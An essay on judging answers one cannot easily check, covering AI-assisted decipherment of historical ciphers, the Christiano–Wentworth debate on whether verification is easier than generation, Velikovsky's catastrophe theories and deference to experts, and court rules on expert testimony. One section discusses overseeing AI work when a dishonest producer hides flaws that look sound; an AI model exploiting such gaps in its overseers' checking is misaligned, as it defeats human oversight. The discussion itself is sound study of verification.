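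Nine letters in the fifth line came out as CONERTHTO, which the model reported as unreadable. This counts in favour of the solution, because a solver forcing the text to make sense would probably have forced this part too. KC and Robinson (2026) and others discussed the result in the comments under *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026). A reader there called kjfriedo checked the passage against scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and got the same nine letters. Another reader then proposed that "Conerth" was a variant spelling of a family name, which may be true, though anyone who can invent spellings can make sense of almost any nine letters.

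Oranchak wrote in November that both solutions appear correct, but he could trace the Distich only to an 1834 edition. Kjfriedo had reported that a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland contains the Distich but the British Library's copy does not. The deciphered text doesn't show who printed the cipher or when.

The person who checks a decipherment may know little about the subject. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), the engineer Carter Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which took six hours. Church went over the result for several evenings and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, to verify it.

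The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model worked from one blurry reproduction of the letter in a 1969 army journal, and that it both transcribed the marks and broke the code. The model therefore had some freedom to read a doubtful mark in whichever way made better French. Over two dozen lines, that freedom is unlikely to produce a coherent false letter, but it could more easily produce a wrong detail. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops, and a sentence may read equally well with the wrong town or the wrong number of men.

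An independent document can help check such details. William Perwich wrote a coded letter from the French court on 9 April 1670, and in September 2025 a lone codebreaker and a team of three, including Tomokiyo, each solved it. According to Languagehat's *Perwich Letter Deciphered*, Ruth Selman, who had set the challenge, found the solutions convincing because they made sense as a known type of cipher and contained court gossip that the Venetian ambassador had also reported that day.

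Tomokiyo's blog Cryptiana (2026) still listed three ciphers from the correspondence of the emperor Charles V as unsolved in April. In October 2026, he said that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. He also noted on the blog that some other solutions to the emperor's ciphers still needed attention from someone who knows Spanish, since a checker who can't read the language has to take the most important evidence on trust.

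### Readings that fit too easily

Every free choice that a solver makes while decoding uses up some redundancy. If the solver has *c* bits of choice per letter, the unicity distance for a simple substitution rises from 88.4 / 3.2 to

88.4 / (3.2 − *c*).

If the solver can replace each decoded letter with any of four, *c* is 2 and the distance is 74 letters. With eight options, the distance is about 440 letters. With ten, *c* is about 3.3, which is more than the redundancy of English, so no amount of text is enough.

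Many claimed solutions to the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book of well over 30,000 words in an unknown script, have had this problem. In 1921 the philosopher William Newbold announced that the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon had written it. Newbold saw tiny shorthand signs within the pen strokes, turned them into letters and rearranged the letters to make Latin. Ten years later John Manly showed that the signs were cracks in the ink and that Newbold's method could produce many different texts. Rearranging alone gives a solver a lot of freedom, because ten different letters have 3.6 million possible orders. That is about 2.2 bits per letter, and longer blocks give more.

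In 2016, the computer scientists Bradley Hauer and Grzegorz Kondrak also proposed a solution that relied on rearranged letters. Their program suggested that the text might be Hebrew with the vowels left out and the letters of each word rearranged. With some spelling corrections, the opening became a roughly grammatical sentence about a woman making recommendations to a priest. Unlike Newbold, they warned that the result might only reflect how much freedom anagrams allow. In a book this long, a correct key should make page after page readable, so a solution that works for only a few lines is probably wrong.

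Letting each symbol stand for a whole word gives a solver even more freedom. Láng points out that the same text can be turned into a prayer or a string of profanities, and advises against the method because it "works too easily". But he thinks two researchers have read the Rohonc Codex, another mysterious book, in roughly this way. They required each symbol to keep one meaning unless they could justify an exception, and the vocabulary they worked out from some passages let them read others. Those passages contained the Lord's Prayer and the right numbers from the Gospels, such as five loaves and two fish. Still, checkers have to spend a long time learning the proposed language before they can judge it.

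Trying a method on a text that contains no message is also a useful test. The journalist Michael Drosnin claimed to find predictions in the Hebrew Bible by picking out letters at equal intervals, and said he would take his critics seriously if they found assassinations in *Moby Dick*. The mathematician Brendan McKay and his colleagues soon found several, including those of Abraham Lincoln and John F. Kennedy. The method produces convincing messages whether or not anyone put them there, so its results are not evidence of a hidden message.

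### Is checking easier than finding?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, believes that checking is much easier than finding in almost every field. For example, people can recognise a good computer science paper they could not have written, or test a quantum computer they could not have built. He therefore expects that people will be able to give AI systems much of the work of making AI safe and check the results. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks this is badly wrong.

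One of Wentworth's examples is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since it can print a word and stop. But no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If H outputs "yes", D runs forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. When given its own text, D would then halt if and only if it doesn't, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

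In practice, the checker can send back every program that does not obviously halt and ask for a simpler one. This answers the common reply that her job is much harder than the writer's because he only has to produce one program, while she has to deal with any. She gives up completeness, since she will reject many programs that do halt, but she keeps soundness, since she need never accept one that doesn't. The loss of completeness matters little when simpler programs are easy to write.

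The writer in the example also gives no explanation. If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because the checker can run the program for that many steps. The number may be far too large for this to be practical, which is why the question of whether a program halts is not in NP. More generally, if a method finds an answer and proves it, a checker who knows the method can repeat it, so checking need never be harder than finding.

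These replies are good if the checker can tell what she doesn't understand. A dishonest writer, though, will look for a program that seems obviously to halt but doesn't. Software security has the same difficulty, because it is usually easy to confirm a flaw that someone points out and much harder to confirm that there are none. Christiano proposes having other AI systems look for the flaws and point them out. This resembles an interactive proof in computer science, in which the checker can question the prover.

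Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues more broadly from everyday purchases. He thinks most things in his house could cheaply have been better, in ways he didn't know to look for when he bought them. He says he could not write a test for whether a fridge is the best one for him, even with a perfect simulation of himself, because he doesn't fully know his own long-term values. He also could not easily check that a contractor's code does what he wants and has no security holes, since stating exactly what he wants may take as much work as writing the code. He concludes that most real problems lie outside NP.

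One reader objected that choosing a fridge is not a problem in the technical sense, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is in NP. This is correct, but it doesn't help the buyer, who can't get a certificate for an answer to a question she can't state precisely. Another reader replied that buyers have little time and only need a purchase that improves their lives, and that when he looks into popular products he mostly finds clever ideas he had missed. That seems a fair defence of ordinary shopping, where a mediocre fridge does little harm, but it is less reassuring about work in which one hidden mistake could be disastrous.

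How hard an answer is to check also depends on the task and on preparation. Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether it works. Preparation can make checking easier, for example when someone writes thorough tests for a program before anyone submits a solution.

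Examples from experience are weak evidence about how often checking fails, because people only learn of the mistakes that someone notices. Christiano's supporters can fairly say they know of few flaws that a competent person could not confirm once someone had pointed them out, but Wentworth's supporters can reply that hardly anyone would know if such flaws were common. To measure how often checkers miss mistakes, researchers have to give them answers known to be wrong, as Trouche and colleagues did when they changed one word of the riddle and kept the old arguments.

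## Velikovsky's ancient catastrophes: a convincing argument outside the reader's field

In 1950 the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky published *Worlds in Collision*, which argued that planets had nearly collided with the Earth within recorded history. Around 1500 BC, he wrote, Jupiter threw out a huge comet that passed close to the Earth during the Israelites' exodus from Egypt. Iron dust from its tail turned the waters red, edible carbohydrates fell as manna, and an electrical discharge parted the Red Sea. On a later pass the comet briefly stopped the Earth's rotation, which he said was why the sun stood still for Joshua. The comet then disturbed Mars and finally became the planet Venus. Mars, in his account, came close to the Earth several times in the eighth and seventh centuries BC.

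Velikovsky's evidence came mainly from myths and ancient records. He reasoned that if peoples who lived far apart told similar stories of disaster, they had probably seen the same events. Egyptian records, as historians date them, don't fit the biblical account. *Ages in Chaos* (1952) addressed this by claiming that the accepted histories of Egypt and Israel are misaligned by five centuries, and it placed the Exodus at the fall of Egypt's Middle Kingdom.

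Astronomers and nearly all historians reject these theories. The planets could not have moved as Velikovsky described without violating conservation of energy and angular momentum, and ice cores, tree rings and lake sediments contain no trace of such catastrophes. Even so, *Worlds in Collision* topped the *New York Times* bestseller list for 11 weeks, and Velikovsky still lectured to large student audiences in the 1970s.

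Steven Shapin, reviewing a history of the affair for the London Review of Books, attributes much of the theory's appeal to the Cold War, when many young people already feared the end of the world. Velikovsky also believed that humanity had repressed its memory of the disasters, so the anger of scientists seemed to confirm his theory. But they would also have rejected a theory that was simply wrong, so their rejection was hardly evidence for it. Some scientists threatened to boycott the textbooks of his publisher, Macmillan, which soon gave up the book, and this looked like a conspiracy to Velikovsky's supporters.

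### Impressive in someone else's field

In *Broca's Brain* (1979), the astronomer Carl Sagan recalls discussing Velikovsky's book with a distinguished professor of Semitics, the study of Hebrew, Akkadian and related languages. The professor called the scholarship on ancient texts nonsense, "but I was impressed by the astronomy". Sagan held nearly the opposite view. He found the collection of legends stunning, although he was no expert on the cultures they came from.

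Other readers reacted similarly. A medical scientist who wrote to The New York Review of Books found childish errors in the physics and chemistry but thought the ancient texts were the most interesting part. In Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsky*, someone who first read the book in the late 1960s remembers being "awed and impressed" by its comparisons.

The book drew on so many subjects that every reader was a layperson for most of it. Someone who noticed mistakes in one part could still suppose that the rest made up for them. The specialists' reactions are still useful evidence for a reader with no relevant training, if she counts each opinion only within that specialist's field. She should then give a lot of weight to the professor's opinion of the Assyriology and very little to his opinion of the astronomy, and discount most of the praise because it was for parts outside the specialists'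 own fields.

When Sagan looked more closely at the legends, he found many problems with them too. Velikovsky treated the myth that Athena sprang from the head of Zeus as a report of Jupiter ejecting Venus. But the Greeks usually associated the planet Venus with Aphrodite, and Athena with no planet, which few people would guess from *Worlds in Collision*. Velikovsky also compared Indian and Western traditions of past ages that ended in catastrophe, even though the Indian ages last billions of years and his own chronology allows only hundreds or thousands. He proposed that the Bible meant the "chosen" of Egypt when it said the firstborn died. He explained stories about a witch, a mouse, a scorpion and a dragon as sightings of comets pulled into those shapes.

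As with the Voynich manuscript, interpreters can get many different histories out of the same myths if they are free to change a translation, a date or the identity of a god whenever the story doesn't fit. A reader who doesn't know the languages sees the matches but not the choices that produced them.

### Rebuttals and replies

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes this experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019. When he was young, Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed so obviously correct to him that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. He found the replies to the rebuttals just as convincing, and this continued for several more rounds.

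An exchange of letters about Sagan's criticisms shows how this can happen to a careful reader. Sagan estimated that a comet of the right kind would take about 30 million years to hit the Earth, which gives a chance of 1 in 30,000 in any thousand years. For five encounters in the same thousand years, he multiplied the chances:

(1/30,000)^5 ≈ 4 × 10^−23.

In Physics Today's *Sagan versus Velikovsky* (1980), S. F. Kogan of the Technion in Haifa pointed out that Sagan's figure is the chance of five direct hits, whereas Velikovsky had described near misses. According to Sagan's own appendix, a comet is *N*^2 times as likely to pass within *N* Earth radii as to hit the Earth. If *N* is 50, still closer than the Moon, the chance is 2,500/30,000, or 1 in 12. The chance of five such encounters is then about 1 in 250,000, roughly 10^17 times Sagan's figure. Kogan also objected that the encounters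 were not independent, so it was wrong to multiply their chances at all.

Sagan himself had shown that some earlier critics were wrong to argue that everything loose would fly off the Earth if it stopped turning. The ground at the equator moves at about 465 metres per second. If it lost that speed evenly over an hour, the deceleration would be about 0.13 metres per second squared, little more than 1% of gravity. Sagan concluded that not even stalactites would break.

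The astronomer David Morrison conceded in Physics Today's *More on Velikovsky* (1981) that Sagan's probabilities might be "very wrong", but considered them beside the point. He argued that near-collisions only a few thousand years ago should have left plenty of physical evidence, such as widespread volcanic eruptions, disturbed tree rings and melted rock on the Moon, and said there was none. Kogan answered with passages from another of Velikovsky's books, including one about shorelines around the world that had risen by 18 to 20 feet some 3,000 to 4,000 years ago. A reader would need to know some geology to judge this answer.

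Leroy Ellenberger, an editor of the pro-Velikovsky journal *Kronos*, asked in the same issue why no scientist had produced a valid refutation in 30 years. An earlier letter to *Physics Today* had argued that the subject should stay open because Sagan's article was considered the best refutation and was false. Kogan and Ellenberger were right about some of Sagan's mistakes, but a bad argument against Velikovsky is evidence for him only if there are no good ones. Morrison's argument didn't depend on Sagan's calculations. By 1984, Ellenberger had become a vocal critic of Velikovsky.

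Alexander finally stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky when he read other unorthodox writers. Several seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but they traced Noah's Flood to different causes: the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike. If four incompatible theories all seem proven, at least three of the apparent proofs are wrong. A reader can therefore learn that her checking is unreliable without knowing which theory, if any, is right.

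Alexander concluded that false arguments about ancient history convinced him as easily as true ones, so being convinced was no evidence that an argument was true. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If he gave a theory like Velikovsky's a 1% chance before reading the book, being convinced by it would raise that chance to only about 15%, even if true theories convinced him 18 times as often as false ones.

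He goes further than this when he says he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, because an uninformative argument should leave the probability at 1%. He recognises that people who follow his policy will also reject strange conclusions that are true, and in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds strange. He is glad that a few people keep taking such arguments seriously, since they are the ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

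### When to defer

The philosopher John Hardwig had defended deferring to experts more generally in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that if a layperson has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, she has good reason to hold it too, even if she could not follow the expert's reasons. Insisting on her own judgement may be less rational, because it is less reliable than the expert's. Hardwig's examples include a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone.

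Hardwig's argument fits the Velikovsky case well, because each expert was a layperson outside their own field. Sagan suspected that few physicists could comfortably read the ancient languages, and the Semitics professor could not judge the orbits. Even a scientist who rejects the whole theory has to take some of the reasons from others. But laypeople still have to work out who the experts are, and some of Velikovsky's supporters had scientific credentials.

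In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), Michael Huemer compares three ways a person can respond to a controversial question: adopt the experts' view, suspend judgement, or study the arguments and decide for herself. He argues that the third is often the worst. Experts usually know more and have spent longer on the question, so if her conclusion differs from theirs, she is probably wrong. If the experts disagree, she has little reason to expect to succeed where many of them have failed.

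For someone in Alexander's position, this is good advice. Even if everyone followed it, specialists could still look for mistakes in their own fields. But a whole profession can be wrong. A law student who had been researching the history of eugenics commented on Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1927 with one dissent. Deferring to the experts would not have protected anyone from that mistake, although a layperson who weighed the arguments herself might have found them convincing too.

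The rule in Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, which seems to favor checking the argument over deferring to experts, applies only to someone who knows the arguments "fully". A reader of *Worlds in Collision* would have to know whether each step followed, whether the quotations and translations were accurate, and what evidence the book left out. A reader who has followed the text well but doesn't know that the Greeks connected Athena with no planet can still learn a great deal from a classicist's opinion.

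One reader of the essay objected that by rearranging its words, he could argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence. For a layperson, this is often close to the truth. If a specialist has considered everything she has read and understood it better, then

P(truth | specialist's verdict, her impression) ≈ P(truth | specialist's verdict).

Her own impression adds almost nothing, so Yudkowsky's rule works in favour of whichever of them has understood more.

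### Judging the arguer

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) is about what a novice can do when two apparent experts disagree. A novice who understands an argument can be directly justified in believing its conclusion. If she doesn't understand it, she may still be justified indirectly, by signs that one speaker knows more, such as answering every objection when the other doesn't. Goldman also lists four kinds of evidence from outside the debate: agreement from other experts, the speakers' credentials or assessments, their possible biases, and their track records.

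Velikovsky's skill in debate was a poor guide to whether he was right. In 1974 he faced his critics at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The *Transcripts of the Morning and Evening Sessions of the A.A.A.S. Symposium*, later edited by the philosopher Lynn Rose, one of his supporters, record his exchange with Peter Huber. Huber, a statistician who had studied ancient astronomical records, cited a Chinese record of a total solar eclipse on 17 July 709 BC. Velikovsky asked whether the document named the place. Huber admitted that it did not, and the audience laughed. Huber also conceded that Velikovsky had been right in 1951 to reject three other ancient eclipses that an astronomer had used against him. Velikovsky later said, in a statement kept by the Velikovsky Archive, that he had "effectively and forcefully" answered his opponents.

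A Chinese record of an eclipse in 709 BC was strong evidence against Velikovsky. He believed that when Mars came close to Earth in 687 BC, the month shortened from 36 days to about 29.5, a change of some 560,000 seconds. The physicist Robert Newton explained in Physics Today that the eclipse happened when modern theory predicts, and could well have been total in the capital of the Chinese state that recorded it. This limits any change in the month to about 15 seconds. Of the 34 eclipses in the same annals, 32 match modern calculations. Velikovsky could hardly dismiss the annals altogether, since he had used them to date Mars's approach.

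Rose replied that later scribes might have calculated the eclipses instead of copying observations, and that Newton himself had accused the astronomer Ptolemy of faking data in this way. The reply makes sense, because scribes who assumed that the month had never changed would have produced records that fit modern theory. A novice can easily see that Rose answered the objection, but to judge whether the answer is correct, they would need to know how well scribes in ancient China could calculate eclipses.

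Agreement among other experts was a better sign, because those who rejected Velikovsky worked in different fields and gave different reasons. Goldman warns that a second opinion adds nothing if the person would have repeated the first one whether or not it was true, as a guru's follower might. Velikovsky's supporters suspected something similar of astronomers after the threats to Macmillan, but pressure from astronomers at Harvard doesn't explain why Abraham Sachs, a cuneiform specialist at Brown University, rejected Velikovsky's use of Mesopotamian texts.

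Velikovsky's training in medicine and psychoanalysis also counted against him, but credentials are easy to misstate. The programme for the 1974 meeting described Huber as a professor of ancient history. Rose pointed out that Huber was a professional statistician who called himself a "hobby-assyriologist". Both sides could also be suspected of bias, since Velikovsky had books to sell and some of his critics had behaved badly.

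Velikovsky's record of predictions was harder to judge. According to *More Velikovsky Paraphernalia* (2012), supporters produced a pamphlet listing at least eight that they considered confirmed. *Immanuel Velikovsky*, a lecture page at Carleton University, even scores him ahead of conventional astronomy, 5 to 3.5, before explaining that his solar system breaks the conservation laws. His most famous success was that Venus is very hot. But he never gave a temperature, and the astronomer Rupert Wildt had published the idea ten years earlier with an essentially correct explanation. Velikovsky also expected Venus to be rich in hydrocarbons, but its atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide. A list of successes is weak evidence unless someone neutral chooses the predictions, ideally before anyone knows the results.

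Astronomers have a record of this kind for predicting the motions of bodies in the solar system. Goldman points out that a novice who can't assess an eclipse prediction can still look at the sky on the day. She can also find out where astronomers' predictions are less reliable. Sagan notes that after Comet Kohoutek was discovered in 1973, astronomers predicted its path almost perfectly. Predictions of its brightness relied on a guess about how fast its ice would vaporise, and the comet turned out much fainter than many people had hoped. Velikovsky's theory contradicted astronomers about orbits, which anyone can see they predict reliably. A layperson therefore had good reason to reject it without judging his evidence from myths.

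Ancient history offers few such tests. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a *cognitive island* if people need expertise in it to recognise who the experts are. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), he argues that someone with poor judgement in such a subject will tend to choose advisers with similar faults, whose advice then makes her judgement worse. For example, a reader who thought *Ages in Chaos* was excellent history might choose her experts from among the writers in *Kronos*. Ancient chronology isn't a complete cognitive island, since eclipses and tree rings can provide dates, but a dispute about the meaning of a Sumerian hymn is much closer to one.

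### The feeling of having understood

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), Nguyen argues that people can't examine everything, so they tend to use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop investigating. Someone who wants to mislead them can therefore offer a system that makes explanations come easily, and they will stop before they find its faults. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which give their followers a simple way to explain almost anything.

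Velikovsky seems to have believed what he wrote, but his system had the same effect. A reader could use a few near-collisions to explain the plagues of Egypt, the worship of animals and the hostility of Harvard astronomers. Real discoveries also make many things clear at once, so the feeling isn't a sign of error. It misleads when the system would have explained the opposite facts just as easily.

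Experiments show that people often feel they understand things they can't explain. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated themselves again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required real understanding, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Their ratings fell as they discovered what they didn't know.

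Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found it for devices and natural phenomena, but it was much weaker or absent for procedures, film plots and facts such as capital cities. They suggest it arises partly because people mistake seeing many of a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Rebecca Lawson found that many people could not draw a bicycle that would work, although they saw bicycles all the time.

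In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported the same drop in ratings for political policies. People who tried to explain how a policy would work lowered their ratings of their own understanding and also took more moderate positions. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments in 2021, the ratings fell again but the positions did not become more moderate. People may realise that they can't explain how something works and still be just as sure of their opinion about it.

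Admitting ignorance may nevertheless make people more willing to listen to experts. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (2020), Ethan Meyers and colleagues found that people who first discovered gaps in their knowledge gave economists' views more weight relative to the public's.

A reader of *Worlds in Collision* could try a similar exercise by writing out how a passing comet stopped the Earth and what set it turning again at almost exactly the same speed. She would soon notice that she couldn't. The exercise would be less useful for the myths, because she could probably retell the story of Athena and Jupiter easily and still not learn that the Greeks had connected a different goddess with Venus.

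## Expert witnesses: when a court may reject a conclusion that lacks reasons

A judge often knows as little about an expert witness's subject as most of Velikovsky's readers knew about Assyriology, but she has to reach a decision anyway. Unlike ordinary readers, she has the power to refuse to rely on an opinion if the expert doesn't give adequate reasons for it. Courts need this power partly because the parties in American and English civil cases usually choose and pay their own experts. A litigant can consult ten toxicologists and call only the one who agrees with him, so even a witness with an excellent reputation may hold an opinion that most others in the field would reject.

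In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to reject expert conclusions that lacked adequate reasons. In *TUI v Griffiths* (2023), the UK Supreme Court limited judges' power to do this when the other side has not questioned the expert.

### An electrician's lung cancer

Robert Joiner became an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, in 1973. He often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers, and it sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), chemicals that Congress had largely banned five years earlier. Joiner developed small-cell lung cancer in 1991 and sued General Electric and two other manufacturers. He had smoked for about eight years, both his parents had smoked, and his family had a history of lung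 cancer. He therefore claimed only that PCBs had "promoted" the cancer, which would otherwise have appeared many years later, if at all.

Two doctors testified for Joiner. One said that smoking and PCBs had more likely than not caused his cancer, and the other said that the materials he worked with had contributed to it significantly. According to FindLaw's copy of the Supreme Court's opinion, they relied partly on experiments in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected massive doses of concentrated PCBs into their abdomens or stomachs. Joiner was an adult, the fluid he handled generally contained at most 500 parts per million of PCBs, and he had a different type of cancer. One of the experts admitted that no study had shown that PCBs cause cancer in any species other than mice. Joiner's lawyers did not explain how the doctors could draw a conclusion about him from the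 mouse experiments. They argued as if the only question were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion.

The doctors also cited four studies of people:

- Former workers at an Italian factory that used PCBs had more lung cancer deaths than expected, but the researchers saw no grounds for linking the deaths to the factory.
- Workers at a Monsanto PCB plant had slightly more lung cancer deaths than expected, but the difference was small enough to be chance.
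- Workers at a Norwegian cable company had significantly more lung cancer deaths, but they had worked with mineral oil, and the study did not mention PCBs.
- A group in Japan whose members had taken in PCBs also had significantly more lung cancer deaths, but they had eaten toxic rice oil that contained other possible causes of cancer.

The trial judge excluded the doctors' testimony, and an appeal court reversed him. Joiner pointed out that the Supreme Court had told judges, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), to examine an expert's methods and not the conclusions. The Court replied that methods and conclusions are not entirely separate, and that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. A judge need not admit an opinion connected to its data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself said it". The doctors had supplied data and a conclusion,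 but anyone who accepted the step between them would have been taking the doctors' word for it.

Justice John Paul Stevens did not join this part of the decision. He noted that the experts had relied on the work of at least 13 researchers, but that the trial judge had discussed only six of the studies and the Supreme Court had only one of them before it. He also argued that experts can reasonably draw a conclusion from many studies together even if none would be enough alone.

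Stevens is right that several studies together can support a conclusion more strongly than any one of them. If each of four independent studies doubled the odds that PCBs promote lung cancer, together they would multiply the odds by 16. But a study of mineral oil that never mentions PCBs hardly changes the odds, and the Japanese study could not separate the effects of PCBs from those of the other contaminants. The doctors needed to say which studies most supported their conclusion and why.

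The Supreme Court decided only that the trial judge had acted within his discretion. Another judge might have admitted the same testimony, and an appeal court might have had to let that ruling stand too. The decision also did not establish that PCBs are harmless. In 2013 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified them as carcinogenic to humans, based mainly on evidence about melanoma, a skin cancer. The doctors may have been right that PCBs can cause cancer in people, even though the studies they cited did not show that PCBs had promoted Joiner's cancer.

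### The American test since December 2023

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets out what an expert's testimony must satisfy in US federal courts. DLA Piper's *Federal Rule of Evidence 702 amendments take effect* (2023) gives 1 December 2023 as the date of the latest version, and DiCello Levitt's *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony* sets out its text. The witness must be qualified, and the party calling her must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

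- her specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Most of this predates 2023. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee that drafts these rules wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the text because many judges had been admitting experts without deciding whether they met the requirements, leaving the jury to decide how much any weaknesses mattered. The last requirement also changed. It used to cover whether the expert had applied her methods reliably, and it now refers to the opinion itself, which makes it easier to object when she claims more than her methods can support. Forensic evidence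 was one of the concerns. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Eric Lander, who was helping to lead a review for the President's science advisers, asked the committee for standards to stop forensic experts from overstating their results.

Under the rule, the judge checks whether an expert's reasons are good enough for a jury to hear, and the jury then decides whom to believe. The judge doesn't have to agree with the expert, so two toxicologists with sufficient data and reliable methods can both testify to opposite conclusions, although at least one of them is wrong.

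### A stomach illness in Turkey

Peter Griffiths fell seriously ill on an all-inclusive package holiday at a Turkish resort and has had stomach problems since. He sued the travel company, TUI. His main evidence about the cause was a report by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, who concluded that contaminated food or drink at the hotel had probably made Griffiths ill. TUI called no expert and did not cross-examine Pennington. It attacked his report only in its closing submissions (Legal Futures, *Supreme Court*, 2023).

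The report was short, and Pennington had not fully explained why he ruled out other causes. Griffiths had eaten a meal in the local town, for example, and Pennington did not make clear why the hotel's food was a more likely source. The hospital had also found more than one organism that could cause such an illness, and Pennington said little about how each fitted the timing of the symptoms.

Nolan, in *Tui UK Ltd. V. Griffiths [2023] UKSC 48*, summarises the decisions of the four courts that considered the case. The trial judge dismissed the claim because of the gaps in the report. On the first appeal, Mr Justice Martin Spencer found for Griffiths, holding that a court could not fault an unopposed report for such gaps if it was more than a bare assertion. The Court of Appeal restored the trial judge's decision by two to one. The dissenting judge, Lord Justice Bean, thought that Griffiths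 had not had a fair trial and called TUI's tactics "litigation by ambush". In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Spencer.

Lord Hodge, who gave the judgment, held that in civil cases a party must generally cross-examine a witness on any important point that it wants the court to reject. This lets the witness explain the evidence and defend his reputation, and it helps the judge assess the evidence. Pennington might have had a good reason for discounting the meal in town, or he might have had none and conceded the point. TUI waited until its closing submissions to raise the issue, so the court never learned which was true. Joiner's position was different because the manufacturers had openly criticised his experts before the judge ruled, and his side had not answered the criticism.

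Lord Hodge treated the requirement as flexible. It may matter, for example, that the judge limited the time for questions. Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *Griffiths v TUI (UK) Ltd* (2025) and Doughty Street Chambers' *TUI and the 7 exceptions* both cover the circumstances in which a court may reject evidence that nobody has challenged in cross-examination:

1. The point is minor or incidental.
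2. A witness's account of the facts is manifestly incredible.
3. An expert asserts an opinion without giving any reasoning for it.
4. The expert's report contains an obvious mistake.
5. The evidence at trial contradicts the facts that the expert assumed.
6. The expert has already had enough opportunity to answer the criticism.
7. The report does not comply with the court's rules for expert evidence.

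The bare assertion in this list is what *Joiner* called *ipse dixit*. A report with no reasoning leaves the other side nothing to question except the expert's reputation, so it is reasonable not to require them to question the expert. Pennington's report gave little reasoning, but Lord Hodge found enough to place it outside this exception.

The decision makes it easier for a weak explanation to succeed when nobody opposes it. This seems acceptable, because a defendant with a good objection has good reason to raise it, and a judge who raises her own objections to a microbiologist's report may have misunderstood it. But the rule works less well when the defendant can't afford an expert or a long trial, and the court may then have to accept a conclusion whose reasons nobody has tested.

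### Do judges and jurors notice a bad method?

To exclude weak testimony, a judge has to be able to recognise it. In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked 144 Florida judges to consider a lawsuit over a hostile workplace, in which a psychologist wanted to testify about an experiment. The experiment was sound in some versions of the case. In others it had no control group, failed to separate two possible causes, or was run by a researcher who could have influenced the results. The psychologist had published the work in a peer-reviewed journal in only some versions.

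Only 17% of the 144 judges would have admitted the testimony, and neither the flaws nor the publication made a detectable difference. The judges would have excluded good science about as often as bad science. However, only about 24 judges would have admitted the testimony, or roughly six for each version of the experiment, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues found a likely reason in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), a survey of 400 state judges. Nearly all agreed that judges should screen scientific evidence. Under *Daubert*, judges are supposed to consider whether a theory is falsifiable and what a method's error rate is, but only about 6% of those surveyed clearly understood falsifiability and about 4% error rates. They understood peer review and general acceptance much better, and a judge can check both without following the science.

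Jurors also have trouble spotting flaws in an expert's research. McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez (2009) gave 248 jury-eligible adults a written child abuse case in which a defence expert described his own study of how suggestible witnesses are. The study was sound in one version and flawed in three others. Participants rated the sound study above the one with no control group, but not above the one that failed to separate two possible causes or the one whose researcher could have biased the results. The flaws did not affect how credible they found the child.

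Jurors tend to rely on a scientist's credentials when they can't follow the science. Joel Cooper and colleagues showed this in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), using a videotaped trial that, like Joiner's, was about whether PCBs had made someone ill. Mock jurors found an expert with impressive credentials more persuasive than one with modest credentials, but only when the testimony was hard to understand. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on what the expert said.

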